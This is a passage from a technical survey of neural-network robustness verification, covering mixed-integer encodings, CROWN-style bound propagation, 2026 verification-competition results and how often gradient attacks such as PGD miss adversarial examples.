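| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 |
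| Without the restricted input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |
| Without separate l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 |

Progressive tightening only halves the time. It finds the same stable ReLUs as linear programming alone, so the main program is no easier to solve.

The third row uses bounds computed over all possible images instead of over the box around one image. The verifier computes these bounds once, which took 3,593 seconds that the table leaves out, and can reuse them for every image. However, they are much looser. On the two-pixel network at ε = 0.12, bounds of this kind lower the relaxed minimum from −0.063 to −0.836, and the solver has to make up the difference by branching.

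With all three improvements, the solver reached an answer for more than 95% of the images without branching on any binary variable. The average of 1.9 nodes comes from a few hard images, one of which needed 1,387.

Running time also depends on the solver. The times above come from the commercial solver Gurobi. Two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK, averaged 18.9 and 35.8 seconds per image, and GLPK ran out of time on almost 4% of the images.

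Mixed-integer programs of this kind are still in use. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, uses one for smaller networks and computes the bounds for it on a graphics processor.

### Unstable ReLUs and solving time

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of how long a proof takes. Tjeng and colleagues compared five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, some trained adversarially and others with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The "classes ruled out" are those that can never have the highest score, according to the bounds alone.

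| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable (average) | Classes ruled out (average) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer | certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

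The first two networks have identical architectures, but the second has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and takes almost 40 times as long. The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs, and about as many of them are unstable as in the large convolutional network, which is nearly seven times faster. One likely reason is that the bounds rule out none of the slowest network's wrong classes, so they all stay in the program.

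Five networks are a small sample, and the number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain solve time. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had an average of 1,906 unstable ones at a budget of 8/255, but the solver took only 15 seconds per image.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a generator, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. For example, any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so a ReLU that is always on can be replaced by two that are not. Ladner and colleagues report that the rewritten problems are harder to verify and get three times the time limit. The function and the correct answer are the same, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from how the network is written.

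Setting small weights to zero can also make a network easier to verify. Many weights in the one-layer network above were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero, and rescaled the rest. The error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of images that reached the time limit fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. As a result, the proven upper bound on the robust error dropped from 30.8% to 18.3%, though this new bound applies only to the sparse network.

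### A tighter description of each ReLU

The triangle is the tightest convex region for a ReLU if we know only the range of its input s. But s is a weighted sum of pixels or earlier outputs, and the triangle doesn't depend on which values produced it. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) found the inequalities that tighten the region by taking those values into account.

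One of them is enough for the two-pixel network at ε = 0.12. The relaxed minimum was at (0.42, 0.62), where the first pixel is almost as dark as the budget allows. The second ReLU can't be on there, because even with the second pixel at its brightest, it needs a first pixel above 0.48. The inequality that captures this is

y2 ≤ x1 − 0.38 − 0.1·a2.

If a2 = 0, the inequality requires 0 ≤ x1 − 0.38, which is true for every allowed image. If a2 = 1, it requires x1 + x2 − 1.1 ≤ x1 − 0.48, which is true because x2 is at most 0.62. So the inequality keeps every real image while excluding the false solution at (0.42, 0.62). Adding it raises the relaxed minimum from −0.063 to 0.02, which certifies the image without branching.

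The difference can be much larger for ReLUs with many inputs. Anderson and colleagues consider a ReLU that sums its inputs. With 100 inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1, the usual encoding allows an output of 5 at a corner of the input box where the inputs cancel and the true output is zero.

There is one such inequality for every subset of a ReLU's inputs. A ReLU whose input is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 65,536 of them, which is too many to write down in advance. But each input contributes to the right-hand side separately, so a single pass through the inputs finds the inequality that a given relaxed solution violates most. The solver can start from the usual encoding and add inequalities only when a relaxed solution violates them.

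Anderson and colleagues tested this on 100 problems from a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 30 minutes. The geometric mean time was 174 seconds. By the same measure, Gurobi averaged 1,233 seconds on the usual encoding, and it failed to finish 79 of the problems. An alternative that is equally tight for each ReLU, but gives each one its own copy of its inputs, averaged 890 seconds. These runs computed the exact worst-case score difference, which takes more work than checking whether it is negative, and the network had not been trained to be easy to verify.

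The inequalities are the best possible for each ReLU on its own, but combining them doesn't necessarily give a perfect description of the whole network, as Anderson and colleagues note. Larger networks therefore still need branching.

### Fewer binary variables

Some unstable ReLUs don't need a binary variable. In the two-pixel network, the first ReLU's output, y1, is added to the margin, so minimising the margin pushes y1 down to the lowest value that the constraints y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≥ s1 allow, which is ReLU(s1). The second ReLU's output, y2, is subtracted, so minimising the margin pushes y2 up, and only a binary variable can stop it at ReLU(s2). Splitting on the second ReLU was enough because the first was already at its correct value.

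Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) turn this observation into a general encoding in *SART*. It applies directly only to the last hidden layer, where each output enters the objective with a fixed sign. Outputs of earlier layers enter the constraints, where the encoding keeps one binary variable per unstable ReLU. But a verifier that computes bounds layer by layer treats each layer in turn as the end of the network, so the saving recurs at every layer. An unstable ReLU then needs a binary variable for only one of the two bounds, lower or upper, on a later value, which halves the total for its layer.

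In tests on ten networks with 100 images each, the new encoding finished one to six more images per network within 2,000 seconds than a standard encoding did. Average times fell by 10.0% to 34.4% when Xu and colleagues excluded images that timed out, and by 1.8% to 23.5% when they included them. Both encodings used the larger of −l and u as a single constant for each ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues had already shown how much time this can waste, so the gain over an encoding with separate l and u may differ.

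*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second proposal from that year, numbers the pieces of an activation function in binary, so that 16 pieces need four binary variables instead of 16. This is useful for the specialised hardware it targets, which can hold few variables, and for functions with many steps. For a ReLU, which has two pieces, it saves nothing over the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, because both use one binary variable.

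### Reusing earlier work

Finding a minimum distortion by binary search requires solving nearly the same program repeatedly. A warm start reuses the tree from an earlier run. In the two-pixel network, the split on the second ReLU gives a lowest margin of 0.1 in one case and 0.5 − 4ε in the other. Both are valid lower bounds for any budget, so after solving ε = 0.12 we can certify ε = 0.124 without solving another program. In larger programs, too, the solution of each linear program provides a bound that is linear in the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints, and a new budget changes only those constants.

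Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested warm starts on three MNIST networks with a limit of one hour per problem. The results depended on which problem came first:

| Earlier problem | Network | Average from scratch | Average with warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| another budget, both robust | smallest | 538 s | 16 s |
| another budget, both with failures | two layers of 256 | 142 s | 731 s |
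| another image | two layers of 256 | 1,635 s | 295 s |
| another network | four layers of 256 | 978 s | 350 s |

Warm starts helped most with proofs of robustness, cutting solving time by up to 97%. They slowed searches for failures in 116 of 120 cases, although those searches were fairly quick without them. With warm starts, the solver also finished many problems that had previously timed out. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 300 of 474, but the counts in its table add up to 255.

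The baseline was weak because Bosman and colleagues used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that supports warm starts but that nobody had compared with the best solvers on this task, and left out the advanced bounds that current verifiers use. Tighter bounds would leave less branching for a warm start to save. A warm start also needs an earlier solution, so it suits a binary search better than a single question about one image.

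### Why some networks stay hard

None of these improvements guarantees a quick answer for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete using a translation from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", each with three parts, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

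To turn a formula into a network, we give it one pixel per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes one ReLU. For "A or not B or C" it is

ReLU(1 − x_A − (1 − x_B) − x_C),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Pixels can also take values between 0 and 1, so we add a term for each variable that penalises them:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let the margin be the sum of these terms. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every pixel is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The margin is positive at the grey image with every pixel at 0.5, and a budget of ε = 0.5 allows every possible image. If we count a tie as a failure, as the integer program does, the network has an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution.

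The network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of the same size, built from 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can use the benchmark to catch verifiers that give wrong ones.

A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open, so NP-completeness doesn't show that verification must take exponential time. The networks in the proof are also built to be difficult, with an enormous budget and every ReLU chosen to encode a piece of logic.

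The difficulty also depends on the number of pixels. Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and inputs, the number of rounds their solver needs grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This guarantee is useful for two pixels, but for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the exponent in the bound is more than 1,500, even with a single layer.

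## Verifiers built for neural networks and the sizes they reach

A mixed-integer solver solves a linear program for the whole network at every node of its search tree. This takes too long when the network has many thousands of ReLUs and the tree keeps growing. Verifiers built for neural networks instead compute a bound at each node that is faster to compute, by passing linear functions backwards through the layers. This takes little more than matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound hundreds of nodes at once.

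In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) compared the time Gurobi and their own GPU routine took to tighten bounds during branch and bound. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, even when they stopped it after ten iterations. The GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds, about 880 times faster, and its bounds were almost as accurate.

The leading verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It combines three methods, CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, each of which builds on the one before.

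### CROWN: two lines for each ReLU

CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with one line below it and one above. If the ReLU's input s lies between l and u, then

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. To bound the margin from below, CROWN works from the output back to the pixels:

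1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. Stable ReLUs are already linear.
3. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat line 2 for that layer, and continue until only pixels remain.
4. Set each pixel to whichever end of its range makes the linear function smaller.

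For an ℓ∞ budget, line 4 lowers the function by ε times the sum of the absolute pixel weights, as an FGSM step does for a linear model. The procedure needs the bounds l and u on every ReLU's input, so CROWN first applies it to those inputs, one layer at a time.

In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.12, the first ReLU's input ranges from −0.04 to 0.44 and the second's from −0.34 to 0.14. The first output has a positive weight in the margin, so αs1 replaces it. The second has a weight of −2, so its upper line, 0.292·s2 + 0.099, replaces it. Writing δ1 and δ2 for the changes to the two pixels gives

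m(x) ≥ −0.04 + 0.2α + (α − 0.583)·δ1 − (α + 0.583)·δ2.

Most of the first ReLU's range is above zero, where a slope of 1 is exact, so α = 1 is a natural choice. The right-hand side then has a minimum of −0.08, at δ1 = −0.12 and δ2 = 0.12. This is a little worse than the −0.063 from linear programming.

### α-CROWN: better slopes

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient ascent on the bound. In the example, a slope of 0 gives −0.18, a slope of 1 gives −0.08, and the best slope, 0.583, gives −0.063. At the best slope, the weight of δ1 is zero, so the first pixel no longer affects the bound.

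The result equals the linear-programming bound. No slope can give a tighter bound here, because the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s already imply all these lower lines. Each slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop improving the slopes at any time. In deeper networks, α-CROWN also optimises the ranges of the earlier ReLUs, so its final bound can be tighter than the bound from a linear program that keeps those ranges fixed.

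### β-CROWN: adding the branching constraints

When branch and bound splits on a ReLU, each of the two cases adds a constraint on that ReLU's input. But line 4 of the CROWN procedure searches the whole box for the worst image, which may violate the constraint. β-CROWN accounts for the constraint by adding it to the linear function with a multiplier β.

Suppose the verifier splits on the first ReLU at ε = 0.12 and considers the case where it is off. Then y1 = 0 and s1 ≤ 0. If we ignore the constraint s1 ≤ 0, the bound is −0.18, from the image (0.62, 0.62). But s1 is 0.2 there, so this image belongs to the other case. For any β ≥ 0, β·s1 is never positive in the off case, so we can add it to the lower bound and the bound stays valid. At (0.62, 0.62) the term raises the function by 0.2β. It has the same form as αs1 earlier, so the best multiplier is again 0.583 and the bound is again −0.063.

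The bound is still negative because the second ReLU's upper line uses a range computed for the whole box. Recomputing the ranges of all hidden units at every node takes too long, so verifiers have usually kept them fixed. Clip-and-Verify, Zhou and colleagues' addition to α,β-CROWN, uses the branching constraint to shrink the box. In the example, s1 ≤ 0 limits the first pixel to at most 0.42 and the second to at least 0.58. In this smaller box, s2 is at most −0.06, so the second ReLU is always off and the verifier can certify the case.

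After shrinking the box, the verifier can reuse the linear functions already computed for the hidden units and repeat only line 4. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, this took 0.3 seconds per node, while recomputing everything took 10 seconds.

Clip-and-Verify also has a more precise method, which keeps the constraint itself and finds the best multiplier for each hidden unit. With one constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of the multiplier. It bends wherever a pixel's weight changes sign, as at β = 0.583 in the example, so the method can find the maximum by sorting these points. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. On some benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of nodes by as much as 96%.

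Verifiers can also save time by bounding fewer nodes. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split on several ReLUs at once instead of one at a time, then search for the point where the bound first becomes positive. This works if further splits rarely make the bound worse. With α,β-CROWN they sometimes do, because the verifier optimises the slopes again each time. On five networks, the bound never fell along 72% to 99% of the paths through the tree. The new search reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

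### Cutting planes and constraints on several ReLUs

A cutting plane is an inequality that excludes some solutions of the relaxation but no real image that could be a failure. The inequality of Anderson and colleagues from the previous section, y2 ≤ x1 − 0.38 − 0.1·a2, is an example. Bound propagation can use it without a linear-programming solver. We take 7/12 of this inequality and 5/12 of the ordinary constraint y2 ≤ 0.14·a2, so that a2 cancels:

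y2 ≤ 0.583·(x1 − 0.38).

If CROWN uses this as the upper line for the second ReLU and a slope of 1 for the first, it also reaches the bound of 0.02 that linear programming gave with this inequality. The fractions 7/12 and 5/12 are multipliers, which a verifier can optimise in the same way as β.

The search can also supply cutting planes. If a verifier proves that no failure exists with ReLU A on and ReLU B off, the inequality a_A ≤ a_B excludes this combination from the rest of the tree. Ladner and colleagues list both general cutting planes and ones inferred from branch and bound among the components of α,β-CROWN.

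Constraints on several ReLUs at once can also tighten the relaxation, but computing them for a whole network is slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) therefore selects only two or three ReLUs from one layer, choosing those whose separate bounds seem to loosen the relaxation most. The method bounds a combination of their outputs in every on/off case and keeps the weakest bound. In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.12, this gives 2·y2 − y1 ≤ 0.08, so the margin is at least 0.02.

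They added the method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and used it once before branching began. On 344 problems with fully connected MNIST networks, Marabou solved 301 with the new constraints and 202 without them. A version that computed such constraints for nearly all the ReLUs solved only 94, because computing them used up too much of the time limit of almost four hours. Of the 99 additional problems solved with the new constraints, 65 involved a single network with eight layers of 100 units.

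### Where integer programming survives

Integer programming is still useful when the remaining problem is small. α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks, and Bright, another verifier in the 2026 competition, can pass individual branches to a mixed-integer solver.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a verifier for ℓ0 budgets needs integer programming. An attacker who can change five pixels of an MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose them and can give them any values. FocusBranch branches on the choice of pixels instead of on ReLUs. It can bound many choices together because the worst case for a linear function is to change the five pixels that lower it most.

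When the bound for a group of choices is negative, FocusBranch divides the group. For example, a group might contain every choice with at least two pixels from the set A, B, C and D. Each pair from this set lies in at least one of the triples ABC, ABD and BCD, so three new groups, each requiring at least two pixels from one triple, cover all the choices. If a group already requires both A and B, FocusBranch can instead create a new group for each possible third required pixel. If it reaches a single choice of five pixels and still has no proof, it gives Gurobi a mixed-integer program in which only those five pixels vary.

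Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks with 384 to 34,688 hidden units, almost all for MNIST or the similar Fashion-MNIST. Some of the networks had undergone certified training for ℓ0 budgets, which makes verification easier. They left out images with known failures, most of them found with the σ-zero attack. FocusBranch certified 99.8% of the remaining cases at a budget of three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 57% at six.

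They also gave Gurobi the complete problem, using the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues with a limit on the number of changed pixels:

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 1,599 proofs | 1,200 proofs |
| Integer programming alone | 1,245 proofs | 0 proofs |

Only 7.4% of FocusBranch's proofs used Gurobi, but integer programming was the better tool for these remaining subproblems. When the researchers replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN on their smallest network, with a budget of three pixels, it took ten times as long on average.

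Much of FocusBranch's speed comes from its hardware. At a budget of five pixels, it certified 641 of 740 cases on four GPUs, while the best earlier ℓ0 verifier certified 375. In a second test, each tool ran on one GPU without parallel processing. FocusBranch still certified more cases than the earlier verifier overall (432 to 352), but fewer on convolutional networks (140 to 155).

### The 2026 competition

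The annual verification competition shows what current tools can do under equal conditions. Each team chooses one of three cloud computers of equal cost, and the time limits for a benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion, so every benchmark has the same weight. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The table shows the four best tools and a simple baseline:

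| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems solved | Proofs | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, optimised slopes, branch and bound on a GPU and mixed-integer programming, and it received no penalty for a wrong answer in the regular track.

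SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branching if they don't settle the problem. It found 85% as many failures as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so branching seems to matter far more for proofs than for finding failures. The comparison is a little unfair to bound propagation, because the organisers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve.

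The total is also a poor measure of performance on image classifiers, because many of the problems don't involve images. Almost a third of them, 1,080, concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Other benchmarks cover aircraft control, power grids and databases.

### How large the image networks are

Four benchmarks test larger or more complex image classifiers. The columns for proofs, failures and unsolved problems refer to α,β-CROWN:

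| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proofs | Failures | Unsolved | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 178 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 111 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, so they are similar in depth to networks in ordinary use. But they were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and removed the images that CROWN alone could certify. They kept a small share of images with known failures to catch verifiers that give wrong proofs. Certified accuracy would also count the removed images, so the share of proofs in the table does not measure it.

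VGG-16 is a standard ImageNet classifier and by far the largest network in the table. Some of its 18 problems allow every pixel to change, while others allow only one, which leaves much less for a verifier to cover. Ladner and colleagues don't say how much a pixel may change, so the 18 proofs don't show that VGG-16 is robust to the size of changes researchers usually test. The time limits were also generous, averaging 20 minutes per problem, compared with 100 seconds for the other three benchmarks.

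The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear in a trained network. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, although the team trained them mainly with PGD. The perturbation budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The team excluded images that CROWN-like bounds could certify and images on which PGD found a failure in 1,000 restarts. α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

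A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a valid failure, and the transformer benchmark contains almost no images on which failures are easy to find. ACT's result therefore needs checking before it can count as an advance. The result also affected the ranking, because α,β-CROWN missed 56 of the 2,400 possible points, 38.5 of them on the transformer benchmark.

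Verifiers also have limits other than network size. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of them restricted to the values −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found failures in 36 of the benchmark's 45 problems, but no tool produced a proof for any of them.

Another benchmark uses six convolutional networks produced by certified training. Its organiser ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, then selected ten for each: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that the verifier had not solved in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 33.

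## Failures that gradient search misses

When an attack finds nothing, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a failure. On networks small enough for a complete verifier, researchers can count how often each happens.

### PGD against exact answers

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on the same test images. The verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had found one, and for others too. Robust error includes the images that a network gets wrong without any perturbation. The last column of the table leaves those out. It takes the images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example, and gives the share on which PGD found none:

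| Network and training | ε | Wrong before perturbation | Robust error found by PGD | True robust error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| same architecture, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| same architecture, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| same architecture, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
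| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% to 50.20% | at least 15% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% | at least 18% |

The CIFAR-10 results are ranges because the solver ran out of time on some images.

On the first network, 9,589 of the 10,000 test images survived PGD, and 27 of these had an adversarial example. On the fourth, 6,078 images survived, and 976 of these (about one in six) had one. Surviving PGD was therefore strong evidence of robustness for the first network but weak evidence for the fourth. The first four networks share an architecture, but each had certified training for its own budget, so the rise in missed failures may come from the training as well as the larger budget.

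Tjeng and colleagues used plain PGD on small networks, before AutoAttack existed. A more thorough gradient search would have found some of the failures they missed, but perhaps not all. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST image of an eight at ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts never changed the network's prediction, but a mixed-integer solver found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a two. The perturbation was in one corner of the allowed box, and the gradients did not lead there.

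### Misses close to the budget

To find out which failures PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable MNIST images by minimum distortion and ran PGD on each image from a single random start. PGD did very well when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that distortion approached ε.

Their explanation relies on basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which the search ends at an adversarial example. With one random start, PGD's chance of success is the share of the allowed box that these basins fill. If the nearest failure is much closer than the budget allows, misclassified images probably take up more of the box, and more starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues offered this as an intuition and found that success rates fitted it, but they did not measure the basins.

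In the two-pixel network we can measure the basin exactly. PGD succeeds from any start where the pixels add up to more than 1.1, and these starts fill a share of the box equal to

½ · (1 − 0.05/ε)².

The share of starts that reach a misclassified image is 35% at ε = 0.3, 22% at ε = 0.15 and 18% just above the minimum distortion of 0.125. At the smallest of these budgets, the set of misclassified images has shrunk almost to a single point, but nearly one start in five still reaches it because the slope leads there. A basin can therefore be much larger than the set of failures inside it. The share falls much more slowly as ε shrinks than it does in the MNIST networks.

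When two images had the same small minimum distortion, PGD succeeded less often on the network trained for the larger budget, even though the failure was further inside that budget. Distance from the budget therefore doesn't fully explain why PGD misses failures. Training for larger budgets may also make the basins smaller.

Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could exploit the pattern. A network trained to have as many minimum distortions as possible just below ε would look robust under PGD without being robust. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks that hide failures more directly, in order to test verifiers. For half of their images, they chose a random perturbation within the budget and a random wrong label. They then trained each network with two losses at once:

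- The first loss makes the network return the wrong label at the chosen point. It stops pushing once the wrong class leads by a small fixed amount, because a larger lead made the failure easier for attacks to find.
- The second loss is adversarial training, which removes the failures that PGD can find. It uses perturbations from several recent rounds of training, because correcting only the newest ones often brought old failures back.

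After training, they discarded every image on which a stronger attack found a failure, which left 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks. Kaulen and colleagues included problems of this kind in the 2025 verification competition, and each problem had a failure.

### How far attacks land from the nearest failure

Carlini and colleagues measured misses as distances. They took ten MNIST images and, for each of the nine wrong labels, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and then searched for the true minimum with Reluplex. The network was tiny, with three layers of 24 hidden units, and they also tested an adversarially trained version of it. Many searches timed out:

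| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

On the ordinary network, only six of the ℓ1 searches finished, too few to interpret.

The attack came within 12% of the minimum distortion on average in ℓ∞ and within about 6% in ℓ1. Carlini and colleagues took this as evidence that gradient attacks are close to the best possible. But an attack with errors of this size can still miss failures when the minimum distortion is just under a fixed budget. For example, if an attack always overshoots by 10%, then at ε = 0.1 it misses every image whose minimum distortion is between 0.091 and 0.1.

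In many cases, the error was much larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall. It found the true minimum when the researchers first moved the image slightly towards that minimum, but random first moves did not help much.

These errors tended to occur together on the same image. For an image of a nine on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than the ones the attack found, depending on the target label. For most targets, the attack's first steps led away from the nearest failure. Nine targeted attacks on one image are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent tests.

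Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to test adversarial training. In the 35 cases where the ℓ∞ search finished on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, the training raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these minimums are exact, no future attack can find smaller distortions in those cases. The attack's average distances were 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so it overestimated both networks' robustness but compared them almost correctly. The finished cases were mostly images with nearby failures. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished searches and 0.063 over all 90.

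Gradient search can also make the less robust of two networks look more robust. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compares PGD with exact verification on networks whose internal values are restricted to two levels. At the smallest perturbation budget tested, training against larger perturbations raised verified accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD. The gap between the two measures narrowed as the training perturbations grew.

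### Stronger attacks

On larger networks, researchers can rarely compute the exact miss rate, but they can bound it. For the CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues, AutoAttack found failures on 1,082 images that the network had initially classified correctly, and the verifier left 331 images undecided. AutoAttack therefore missed between 0% and about 23% of the vulnerable images, depending on how many of the 331 have failures.

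For the vision transformers that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN found no failures among the images tested, all of which had survived 1,000 restarts of PGD. This is some evidence that PGD misses few failures, but the failures it misses are hard for a verifier to find too, so some may be among the 77 images that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

A different attack can reveal failures that gradient search missed, without a formal proof. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, searched ReLU networks without using gradient descent, so they had no step size to choose. The networks' accuracy under this attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, so both of those attacks had missed failures on some networks.

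*E-Globe* (2026) measures how close PGD comes to the lowest margin in the box. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, PGD took 0.002 seconds on average, but its results were often more than 0.2 from the optimum. The paper's new method, which treats the search as a nonlinear optimisation problem, came within 0.005. This gap matters for a robustness test only when PGD stops above zero and the true minimum is below it. If PGD reaches a margin of −0.3, it has already found an adversarial example, even if −0.6 is possible.

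### Gradient masking

Some defences make gradients useless, so gradient search fails even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence can do this and develops an attack technique to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope. Suppose we round both pixel values to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before passing them to the two-pixel network. The network still misclassifies (0.65, 0.65), but its output no longer changes when a pixel value changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

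To fix this, we run the real defence forwards but replace the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. For rounding, we can treat the output as equal to the input. Starting from (0.60, 0.56), the network receives (0.60, 0.55), where both ReLUs are on, and the approximate gradient is (−1, −3). The search then brightens both pixels and reaches the failure. The same substitution works for other processing that returns nearly the same image, such as removing noise. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation in the forward direction as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

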